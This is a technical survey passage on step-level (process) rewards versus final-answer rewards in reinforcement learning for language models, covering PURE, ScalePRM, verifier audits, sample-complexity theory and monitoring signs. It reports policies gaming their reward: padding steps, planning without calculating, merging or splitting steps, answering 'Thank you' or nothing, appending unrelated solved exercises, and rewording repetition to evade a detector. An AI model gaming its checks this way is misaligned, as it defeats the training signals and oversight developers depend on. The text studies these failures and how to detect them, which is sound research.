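Delta alone still favours easy steps over useful ones. At any point in a solution, a restatement scored at 0.98 has a higher return than a useful calculation scored at 0.80. Applying Clip first, with a threshold of 0.7, would set both scores to 0. This may be why the two rules worked best together.

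On MATH, the combination beat the outcome reward alone for five of the six Qwen models that Gao and colleagues trained, but always by less than one point. Its main benefit was preventing the damage that raw step scores had caused.

Simpler remedies, such as penalising length or dividing the reward by the number of steps, did not reliably stop padding. With the length penalty, a solution padded with nonsense such as "Step done" or a repeated middle step could still receive a higher reward than the original. With enough copies of the last sentence, the padded version received a higher reward under both remedies.

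### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought the lowest-score rule from best-of-N selection into training with a method called PURE. If r_t is the score of step t and w is the step with the lowest score, the return of step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w

G_t = 0 if t > w

When a solution's reward is its lowest step score, padding it with good steps can't raise the reward. Every step up to the worst one is penalized for it, and later steps are neither rewarded nor penalized.

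To avoid rewriting the training software, PURE changes the step rewards and then adds them up as usual:

new reward of step i = r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T)

The weights favour low scores. As T approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum becomes the minimum.

A training example shows the difference. The policy had to rotate a complex number around a point. It wrote three planning steps and six calculation steps, and made its first mistake in step 5. The PRM gave the mistaken steps negative scores. The last column uses T = 1, which only roughly approximates the minimum.

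| Step | PRM score | Return from adding scores | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Adding the scores encourages the planning and discourages every step of the calculation, including the correct fourth step. The policy can raise its reward by planning and never calculating. PURE discourages all nine steps, the first mistake most. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1 in their experiments, which would put about 82% of the weight in this example on step 7, the worst step.

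In one study, researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they added up the step scores, training collapsed by the 25th update. By the 80th, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on five tests had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. Mixing in some outcome rewards did not prevent the collapse.

With PURE, training on step scores alone stayed stable for more than 200 updates. Around update 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the process reward rose. The policy eventually exploited the PRM in every run that used only step scores.

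### Too few steps

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their policies exploited step scorers. The first was to plan without solving. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, a policy wrote seven headed paragraphs about which identities to apply. In the last paragraph it proposed adding the results, but it had not calculated any.

The second exploit was to write the whole solution as one step. The software split solutions at blank lines, so the policy stopped using them. In one geometry problem, it wrote the solution as a single block and gave a length as √545 instead of 30.

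The cause was the baseline, which subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step at every step. Suppose this average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a process reward of 0.5. The baseline subtracts 1.0 from a ten-step solution, leaving −0.5, but only 0.1 from a one-step solution, leaving +0.4. The researchers switched to a per-token baseline and divided it by the maximum allowed length instead of each solution's length.

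The third exploit was to write no solution. The policy answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM gave these answers high scores. A conventional PRM scores each step without access to what follows, so it can't distinguish a harmless opening remark from a complete answer. This was the most common exploit in the runs without outcome rewards, and training eventually ended with the policy answering this way.

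Scoring a solution by its worst step stops good steps from making up for bad ones, but it doesn't stop a policy from avoiding bad steps by not attempting the problem.

### Adding a few checked answers

An outcome check gives no reward to a "Thank you" response. Cheng and colleagues therefore kept the reference answers for a random tenth of the problems, about 800, and added an outcome reward on those, while still using step rewards on every problem. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

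| Training signal | Reference answers used | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.5% |
| Outcome rewards | About 8,000 | 48.3% |
| Step scores with PURE | 0 | 49.3% |
| Step scores with PURE, and some outcome rewards | About 800 | 53.3% |

The mixed run was as stable as the run with outcome rewards alone. The runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

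The accuracy gain is less certain than the gain in stability. The mixed run beat outcome rewards by 5.0 points on average, but 4.5 of those points came from one 40-problem test, AMC23. The researchers also report the best saved version of each model, so the 49.3% for step scores alone comes from before the policy learned to exploit the PRM. A developer with no answers to check against would not have known when to stop training.

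The outcome check also misses repetition when the final answer is right. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, a 7-billion-parameter general model collapsed at update 365. Its wrong solutions had been getting long and repetitive for some time without doing any harm. The first highly repetitive solutions with right answers appeared at update 361 and earned the full outcome reward. Within five updates, the policy was repeating itself endlessly.

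Cheng and colleagues tried to stop this repetition by giving repetitive solutions no outcome reward. Their detector looked for long stretches of identical text, so the policy learned to repeat itself in slightly different words. The PRM did not detect the repetition either, because PRM800K contains no examples of it.

### Exploiting a verifier that writes out its checks

Cheng and colleagues suggested that generative verifiers might recognise empty answers and repetition. *ScalePRM* used such a verifier in reinforcement learning, and the policies exploited other weaknesses.

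The verifier learned from the majority-vote labels mentioned earlier, which need no reference answers. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked them. The researchers then picked one written check that agreed with the majority on every step and trained the verifier to imitate it.

On 788 steps the researchers labelled, the majority labels agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Letting the checker see the reference answer produced labels that trained a slightly worse verifier, which scored 66.4 on ProcessBench instead of 67.5. This seems to be because the checker tended to approve flawed steps when a solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong.

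For reinforcement learning, the best version of the verifier wrote an explanation for each step, then a label, and finally a verdict on the whole solution. The researchers compared four ways of turning this output into a training signal:

- **Verdict only.** The reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Verdict and share of correct steps.** The reward is 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps).
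- **Selective advantage.** The verdict sets the advantage, but only correct steps in solutions with a positive advantage and incorrect steps in solutions with a negative one keep it. All other steps get 0.
- **Separate step rewards.** Each step earns +1/K or −1/K. The step advantages count for 20% and the verdict for 80%.

When the verifier's verdict was the only reward, the policy learned to solve a different problem from the one asked. One question asked how long a walk takes at a given speed, and the right answer was 204 minutes. The policy answered 2.5, then added and correctly solved an unrelated exercise in multiplying a matrix by a number. The verifier judged the added exercise and gave the full reward. Training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. A verifier that judged only the final answer, without labelling steps, also failed, but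 not until after about update 400.

A few format rules stopped this. Each solution had to contain exactly one marked answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Software gave a reward of 0 to any solution that broke these rules.

The step splitting mentioned earlier appeared when the reward included the share of correct steps. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 at update 270, when it used one step to note that 17 is a number in base b and another to note that 97 is too. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70. If a solution has one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%. This gain is small, but GRPO magnifies small differences when the verdicts in a group are all the same.

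Selective advantage caused even more growth without a penalty on the number of steps. The verifier performed poorly on very long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. Almost every step in an accepted solution therefore kept its positive advantage, and selection had little effect.

When each step was rewarded separately without such a penalty, the policy did the opposite and put its whole solution in a single step, as expected from the arithmetic at the start of this section.

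| Training signal | Average on MATH-500 and two years of AIME |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | 38% |
| Verdict only | 41.1% |
| Verdict and share of correct steps | Lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | 44.0% |
| Separate step rewards | 41.2% |

*ScalePRM* reports a main result of 47.4% on average across six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% after training with reference answers. The reward used only the verifier's verdict, not its step labels. The labels may still have helped, because the verifier writes its checks before the verdict. On the three tests in the table, training with a verifier that gave step labels without explanations led to only 34.0%, and training with one that gave only a verdict led to 33.5%.

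Scores from a single attempt per problem are noisy on 30-problem tests such as AIME, but the verdict still leads with 16 attempts per problem. It averages 45.2% across the six tests, compared with 41.4% for reference answers.

The researchers also tried a reward with no trained verifier, in which a solution earned 1 if its answer matched the most common answer among 16 attempts. For 150 updates, this reward worked about as well as using reference answers. The policy then learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

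### Training against verifiers with known flaws

In most experiments, researchers can check whether an answer is right but can't measure exactly how good the reasoning is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true quality of the reasoning. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action, such as sending an email, based on features of the request, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The policy sees the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

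There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can examine them all. For each decision, it finds every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if it lost any member. The true reward is the harmonic mean of two numbers, less penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision:

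precision = share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason

recall = share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, for the reason it covers best

The cited features are the equivalent of steps in a mathematical solution. This makes the task simpler than judging a proof, but the reward still depends on the reasons given as well as the decision.

One explanation from the study cited eight features of a blocked email, but only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a true score of 0.55. A flawed verifier gave it 1.00 because it checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision, a test that an explanation can always pass by citing every feature.

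The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against this verifier for 150 updates. By the end, the verifier's average quality score on new access rules was 0.940, but true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, true quality ended at 0.639. Training on the true reward instead raised true quality to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

In the two flawed runs, the policy learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The average number rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter in words, so a developer monitoring only their length would have missed the padding.

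A verifier that measured recall but not precision had the same effect, giving a score of 0.974 when true quality was 0.692. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found this problem in a more realistic task, training models to compare two answers and explain which is better. At first they rewarded a model for covering the points in a human critique. The model wrote far too many points, which raised its reward but lowered its test results.

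Wang and colleagues then used a score that also counted precision. In long runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became very long. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. They then told the language model that computed the score to check for repeated arguments first.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this before training any policy. They wrote test explanations of known quality, which cited exactly the right features, half of the right features, all features, only irrelevant features, or none. Some explanations stated the wrong decision. The researchers then measured two properties of each verifier.

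Selection error is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half an error. Suppose three explanations have true scores of 1.0, 0.55 and 0.2, and a verifier gives them 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, so its selection error is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. A verifier that guesses at random has a selection error of 0.5.

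The other property is the average difference between the verifier's score and the true score. It is positive for a verifier that scores too high and negative for one that scores too low.

The table gives both measures and the true quality after training, which started at 0.731. Two numbers in the last column are separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average score minus true score | True quality after training |
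|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
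| Lacks one access rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't distinguish similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

A policy can exploit a verifier that overrates a particular kind of bad explanation if it can learn to write that kind. Training then produces more of it. Scoring every explanation too high by the same amount would do no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. A verifier that underrates good explanations wastes some of the training signal, but it does not teach the policy to write a particular kind of bad explanation.

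Three flaws did little or no harm. The verifier with a missing rule, the one that confused similar features and the one that used a language model all gave inaccurate scores but ranked explanations almost correctly. The researchers had expected the policy to exploit the language-model verifier, which at the start of training scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 on average when their true quality was 0.731. The audit correctly predicted that the policy would not exploit it, but the researchers tested this verifier in only one run.

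The verifier that checked only the decision failed in another way. Almost every explanation stated the decision correctly and received a reward of 1. As a result, in 137 of the 150 updates all the rewards in the group were equal and the policy learned nothing.

Random errors gave the policy no pattern to exploit but still lowered quality. Their effect also depended on the training algorithm. In an earlier version of the training setup, which did not limit the size of updates, the 15% error rate reduced true quality to 0.083, though this was measured on only eight requests.

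A simple formula fits the original runs fairly well:

lost quality ≈ β × (selection error) × (share of updates with a learning signal)

Lost quality is measured against training on the exact reward, which averaged 0.871. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. In the first run with the sufficiency check, 55% of updates had a learning signal, so the formula gives a lost quality of about 0.21, compared with the actual 0.204. The researchers fitted the formula after these runs, so this agreement is not a successful prediction.

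### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with different training software, a second model family and several other changes. In all ten new comparisons, the sufficiency check lowered true quality and the policy cited more features. The loss in quality was more than twice its standard error in seven of them. The recall-only verifier again caused a larger loss than most, at 0.122.

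The size of the damage from the sufficiency check did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The original formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the first new run, but the actual figure was 0.084. The researchers tested whether the number of trained parameters or the model's numerical precision explained the difference, and neither did.

Verifiers that scored too high still did more damage for a given selection error. The ratio between the two constants was 2.3 in the original runs and 3.2 in the new ones. The new estimate is compatible with anything from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

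A policy may need some skill to exploit a verifier. The smallest loss, 0.017, came from a weak starting version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. After more initial training on good explanations, the same model lost 0.087. If this holds more widely, a verifier that seems safe with a small policy may not be safe with a stronger one. The study could not test this directly because its largest policy had 4 billion parameters.

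The researchers also adapted 14 real, publicly available sets of access rules. The audit gave similar results on these, but the task was too easy to measure the effect of training. The policy that had learned to pad on artificial rules still padded on five unseen real sets. It cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score of 0.779 was still the highest of any version, because over-citation lowered the score less on these rules. A combined score can therefore hide padding that is visible when precision and recall are reported separately.

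Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers who can't avoid errors to choose a verifier that scores too low rather than too high. This agrees with the earlier argument that false approvals do more harm than false rejections in best-of-N. They also cite a GSM8K experiment in which false rejections did more harm, but the errors in that experiment were random, so the policy had no consistent mistake to exploit.

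### Stronger verifiers

Better verifiers leave policies less to exploit. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a PRM against a second model that changes correct steps into subtly wrong ones, which the PRM learns to catch. This targets a known weakness, since *Reward Under Attack* (2026) finds that PRMs largely ignore changes in style but detect logical errors inconsistently. Such training alone would not stop padding, because the needless steps in a padded solution are often correct.

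*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much a stronger verifier helps on medical and science tasks, where verifiers score responses against a list of criteria. The researchers trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, and had a separate panel of models judge the same responses. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off.

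On HealthBench, an independent medical test, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates. By update 450, it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. However, the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the stronger verifier had newly credited.

### Signs to watch

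The most useful warning sign is a widening gap between the step reward and a check that the policy does not train on. The check can be accuracy on problems with known answers in mathematics, or a stronger verifier or human-graded sample elsewhere. The gap appeared in the PURE runs without outcome rewards, in the critiques of Wang and colleagues, and in the medical runs. Anyone watching only the training reward would have thought all three were improving steadily.

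The number of steps is easy to track, and a sharp change in either direction may mean the policy is exploiting the scorer. The number rose in the runs of Gao and colleagues and doubled on one problem in *ScalePRM*, but fell to one or zero in some of the PURE runs. If the number of steps falls while the total length stays the same, the policy may be merging steps. If both fall, it may have stopped solving the problem.

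Repetition is worth measuring separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. In the run that collapsed at update 365, repetitive solutions with wrong answers were common long before they mattered, but repetitive solutions with right answers first appeared only four updates before the collapse. With so little warning, developers need to save copies of the model often enough to return to an earlier one.

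None of these measures catches everything. The padded explanations of access rules did not get longer, and reworded repetition got past the detector in the PURE experiments. Reading a sample of high-scoring solutions can reveal habits that nobody thought to measure. Developers can also limit how much a policy gains from such habits. VeriGate, for example, uses step scores only when the outcome check gives no signal.

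A more general concern is that rewarding how reasoning reads can make it a less dependable record of how the model reached its answer.

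## Do step rewards beat final-answer rewards in training on mathematics?

Step rewards have beaten final-answer rewards in several published experiments, usually by a few percentage points and with small models. In almost all of them, the run with step rewards also had more information, more computation or help from a stronger model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from rewarding steps. Theory predicts a modest advantage for step rewards in some settings and an enormous one in others, so it doesn't settle the question either.

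### How much data outcome rewards need

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared labelling attempts at a task with a reward for every step and labelling the same attempts with only their total reward. They asked how many attempts a learner needs in each case to find a nearly optimal policy. The learner works offline, meaning it has a fixed set of attempts by an earlier policy and can't make new ones.

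Their method turns totals into step rewards:

1. Split the attempts into two halves.
2. On one half, fit a reward model whose step scores add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals.
3. Use this model to fill in step rewards for the other half.
4. Run any offline algorithm that needs step rewards.

A model's step scores can be individually wrong and still rank policies correctly, because the errors can cancel in a new policy's attempts as well as in the recorded ones. Suppose attempts can reach a certain position by route A or B and leave it by route X or Y, and the fitted scores give the right totals for A–X, A–Y and B–X. If the model overrates A by 0.3, it must underrate both X and Y by 0.3, and so it must also overrate B by 0.3. The total for B–Y is then right too, although the data never contained that combination.

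The proof extends this argument to long attempts and approximate totals. With high probability, and up to a constant,

error in a policy's estimated reward ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all steps, of how often the new policy takes a step to how often the earlier policy took it. If the new policy takes some step in 30% of attempts and the earlier one took it in 3%, C is at least 10. If the data lack a step that the new policy takes, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

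Earlier analyses of outcome data often compared how frequently two policies produce a whole attempt, which gives far larger ratios than comparing single steps. In a task with 20 steps and two choices at each, suppose the earlier policy chose at random and the new one always makes the same choices. Each of those choices is twice as common under the new policy, but the whole attempt is 2^20, or about a million, times as common. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie use the single-step ratio of 2 instead of the million, with an added factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, H. In this sense, learning from outcomes is statistically not much harder than learning from steps.

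Much of this benefit disappears for language models, where the "position" is all the text so far. Two different openings therefore never lead to the same position, and the last position contains the whole solution. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that the ratio for steps then becomes as large as the ratio for whole attempts. Step labels have the same problem, so the theorem still gives neither kind of label a large advantage. But its guarantee is weak for both unless the new policy stays close to the one that generated the data.

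Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more precisely how many extra attempts a learner needs when it sees only total rewards. For a task with H steps, good coverage and step rewards between 0 and 1, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts with only totals, compared with H³/ε² with every step's reward. A ten-step task therefore takes roughly ten times as many attempts with only totals. However, each attempt with step rewards has H labels instead of one, so the total number of labels is about the same.

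### When every step has to be right

These results assume that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. If a derivation counts only when every step is right, the outcome behaves like a product instead, and Ren and Xie prove that learning from outcomes can then take exponentially many attempts.

If a problem has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong choice, and the data come from a policy that chooses at random, about one attempt in a million succeeds. With only a final-answer reward, a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about which steps were wrong. The paper's bound implies that getting within 1/8 of the best policy can take at least 2^18 attempts, about 260,000. With step rewards, a single attempt would reveal the right choice at every step.

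A language model doesn't choose at random, so this worst case hardly matters for a problem it already solves one time in five. The worst case is closest to what happens on problems the model almost never solves, where every solution in a GRPO group is wrong and the outcome reward gives no training signal. Step rewards should therefore help most on problems just beyond the model's ability, which is where VeriGate uses them.

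GRPO also differs from the offline setting because the policy keeps writing new solutions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved that outcome rewards can be enough here too. The number of attempts needed again grows only polynomially with the number of steps, provided that some fixed distribution of data could cover every policy the learner might try. They also constructed a two-step task, with a reward that depends on d numbers, that takes exponentially many attempts in d to learn from outcome rewards but only about d²/ε² from step rewards.

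They also found that the offline method can fail online. A learner that first fits a reward model and then explores with it may get stuck where its attempts never reveal the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fitting rewards and values together, but the optimisation this requires takes a lot of computation. They give a simpler algorithm for tasks in which each action has a fixed result, as when a language model adds a token to a text.

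These results all concern the number of attempts, not computing time. They also assume that at least one of the candidate reward models is nearly correct. They apply to algorithms designed for the proofs, so they don't show that GRPO comes close to the bounds. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any gap between outcome and step rewards in practice probably comes from the algorithms. If so, a better algorithm should improve training with the same outcome check.

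### Step credit from the answer check alone

A developer who can restart the policy from any point can estimate the value of each step by sampling, and then reward the policy for progress. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that this is safe in principle. If μ is any policy used to measure values, then

expected total progress of policy π, measured with μ = J(π) − J(μ)

where J is a policy's average outcome reward. J(μ) is a constant, so the policy that makes the most progress also has the best outcomes. Values themselves lack this guarantee. In one task that they constructed, the policy with the highest total value falls short of the best outcome reward by at least 1/3, on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore call the common practice of training on estimated values "theoretically incorrect".

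The guarantee covers only the total and doesn't imply that progress rewards speed up learning. Setlur and colleagues showed that rewarding a policy for its own progress can help only by making the updates less noisy.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit of crediting each step separately. At each step of a training solution, the current policy writes nine continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value at that point. The change in value over a step is the advantage of every token in it. For example, if four of nine continuations succeed before a step and seven of nine succeed after it, the advantage is +0.33. The policy doesn't train on the continuations, and the method needs no verifier beyond the answer check.

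Ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates values with a trained network. To test that network, the researchers treated the success rate over 256 continuations as the true value, then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so barely more often than chance. Its errors also grew later in the solutions, while the sampled estimates became more accurate. The usual measure of such a network's quality did not reveal these problems, since the network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns.

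The sampled estimates came within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, while the network's estimates gradually improved to 65%. Nine continuations rarely give an estimate this close when the true value is near the middle of the range, so at most points the policy must have almost always succeeded or almost always failed. This fits another finding from the same work, that most steps barely change the chance of success.

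Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. They gave every method 64 training solutions per problem, not counting the extra continuations. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and the other methods on both datasets, with a larger lead on the harder MATH problems.

| | 1.1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown per training iteration, compared with PPO | Up to 5 times | Up to 2 times |
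| Reduction in updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

This is good evidence that poor credit assignment holds outcome training back, because VinePPO and PPO differ only in how they estimate values. The researchers also tuned the other settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, which if anything favoured PPO.

The method takes a lot of compute for long reasoning. MiniMax-M2's traces average 410 steps, so at nine continuations per step, an average trace would need about 3,700 continuations. Developers could sample from fewer points, but they would then assign credit to each step less precisely.

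GRPO already does something similar, without extra sampling, whenever two solutions begin with the same text. For example, in a group of four solutions, two might share opening A and the other two opening B.

| Solution | Opening | Answer | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Right | +1.73 |
| 2 | A | Wrong | −0.58 |
| 3 | B | Wrong | −0.58 |
| 4 | B | Wrong | −0.58 |

GRPO raises the probability of A in solution 1 and lowers it in solution 2, for an average advantage of +0.58. The average for B is −0.58. The effect is the same as if a PRM had scored each opening by the share of its solutions that succeeded, which is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that, in general, the hidden step reward is the average outcome of all the solutions in the group that share the text up to that point. It also reports that such shared openings are very common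 in practice.

GRPO therefore assigns credit more precisely than it seems to when each solution is considered alone. But once a solution diverges from all the others, every later token gets the same credit, determined by that solution's outcome. In a long trace, these tokens can make up nearly all of the text.

### The case against step rewards

The strongest practical argument against step rewards is that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded without them. Its developers list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. They say that steps are hard to define, that models may not label them well enough, that people can't label them at the scale required, that PRMs risk reward hacking, and that retraining a PRM complicates training.

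They acknowledge that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but they found the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

R1 shows that outcome rewards are enough to train a strong reasoning model, but its developers published no measurements of their attempt to use step rewards, so it's unclear how much good ones would have added. Some of their objections to step rewards have since weakened, because PRIME and TIPS train verifiers without step labels, and PRIME keeps its verifier up to date during training. Reward hacking remains a serious problem, as the runs with PURE and ScalePRM showed.

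Most later research on training with checkable answers has also rewarded the final answer. In July 2026, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* noted that recent studies do so almost exclusively. In some direct comparisons, adding step scores to the outcome reward made results clearly worse. It lowered accuracy for all three policies trained by Ye and colleagues, and it led to collapse in the experiments of Gao, Xu and colleagues.

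### Two recent results in favour

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* reports one of the largest gains from process rewards. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO.

| Reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| Process only | 63.73% |

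The researchers scored the model's steps without a learned PRM, by comparing them with GSM8K's reference solutions, which include every intermediate calculation. A step scored 1 if it matched the expected calculation to within 0.00001, and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, less a penalty if the solution had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

For example, one problem is to find how much crepe paper will go around a rectangle measuring 20 by 15 feet. If the reference results are 40, 30 and 70, a solution that gets 40 and 30 but adds them to get 80 receives a process reward of 2/3 and an outcome reward of 0. A weak model produces many such nearly correct solutions, and the process reward lets it learn from them.

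The process run had an answer key for every calculation, while the outcome run had only the final answers, so the training signals differ in how much information they contain as well as how finely they are divided. The study does not include the obvious alternative of using that key to train the model to imitate the reference solutions. The untrained model's score is also a weak baseline, because the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

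The ten-point lead is too large to come from the choice of test questions alone, since the standard error of the difference is about two points on 1,319 questions. But each version had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The version with 10% process reward did worse than the one with none. The paper attributes this to conflicting signals, but variation between runs could also explain it.

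The reasoning itself got worse, although the abstract states the opposite. These figures come from 45 test questions.

| Reward | Valid reasoning | Steps that match the reference | Average difference in number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56% | 79% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 40% | 77% | 3.6 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 60% | 84% | 3.5 |
| Process only | 22% | 64% | 6.5 |

The model trained only on process rewards gave the most correct answers but had the least valid reasoning. It often wrote many more steps than the reference, despite the penalty, and sometimes repeated or contradicted itself. The model that also received a small outcome reward had much better reasoning, and its accuracy was less than three points lower. These percentages are rough because they come from only 45 questions, but the gap between 22% and 60% is wide.

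In May 2026, Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested process rewards on logic puzzles in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial stories about people and objects. In deductive tasks, the model works out, for example, who owns a chess piece after a series of sales, loans and gifts. In abductive tasks, it works backwards to recover an event missing from the story. Inductive and analogy tasks concern family relationships.

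The reward for a right answer was

reward = λ × (1 if the whole trace matches the reference, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ)

and a wrong answer earned nothing. With λ at 0.8, a right answer is worth 1 with the correct trace and 0.2 without it. A convincing trace can't earn anything by itself, which closes off some of the exploits described earlier. The trace also gives GRPO something to compare when every answer in a group is right.

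The researchers tried six values of λ from 0 to 1, each with two mixtures of training problems. With outcome rewards alone, the model was worse at abductive tasks than before reinforcement learning. A λ of 0.2 was enough to prevent this. Deductive tasks improved most at 0.8. Gains on the other two types stayed positive but varied without a clear pattern.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Zhu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if both its answer and its trace matched the reference. The process reward targets both, while the outcome reward targets only the answer. A model trained on outcomes could therefore find more right answers and still score lower if fewer of its traces matched. The experiment also doesn't test credit for individual steps, since one wrong step loses the whole trace bonus. The researchers ran each setting only once.

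### What else differed between the runs

Similar doubts apply to the results in earlier sections. The table shows the best-known ones. The accuracies come from different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Outcome reward | With step information | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 36.9% | 41.0% | About a quarter more time per update |
| PURE, with some outcome rewards | 48.3% | 53.3% | Verifier trained on human step labels, but reference answers for only a tenth of the problems |
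| VeriGate, larger policy | 42.0% | 43.6% | Verifier trained partly on a 72-billion-parameter model's judgements |
| ScalePRM | 43.9% | 47.4% | Verifier trained on a 32-billion-parameter model's judgements; reward based on its verdict alone |
| *Reward Granularity in RLVR* | 53.75% | 63.73% | Reference result for every calculation |

Process advantage verifiers also beat outcome rewards, by more than 7%, on Gemma models.

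A verifier trained on the judgements of people or a larger model passes some of their knowledge to the policy. The gain from step rewards may then come from this knowledge, which the policy might also have acquired by imitating the larger model's solutions. Of the methods in the table, PRIME best avoids this problem because its verifier starts from the same model as the policy and learns only from whether final answers are correct.

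Running a verifier takes time that a run using only outcome rewards could spend on more solutions or more updates. Even when total time is counted, PRIME outperforms outcome rewards alone and VinePPO outperforms PPO. Many other comparisons equalise only the number of updates or solutions and leave out the computation needed to train and run the verifier.

Outcome-only baselines that use plain GRPO are weak because they get no training signal from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Replacing those groups with problems that the policy sometimes solves would make the baselines harder to beat. For example, the larger policy of Rezaei Ravari and colleagues beat outcome-only runs on MATH-500 but lost to one on AMC 2023.

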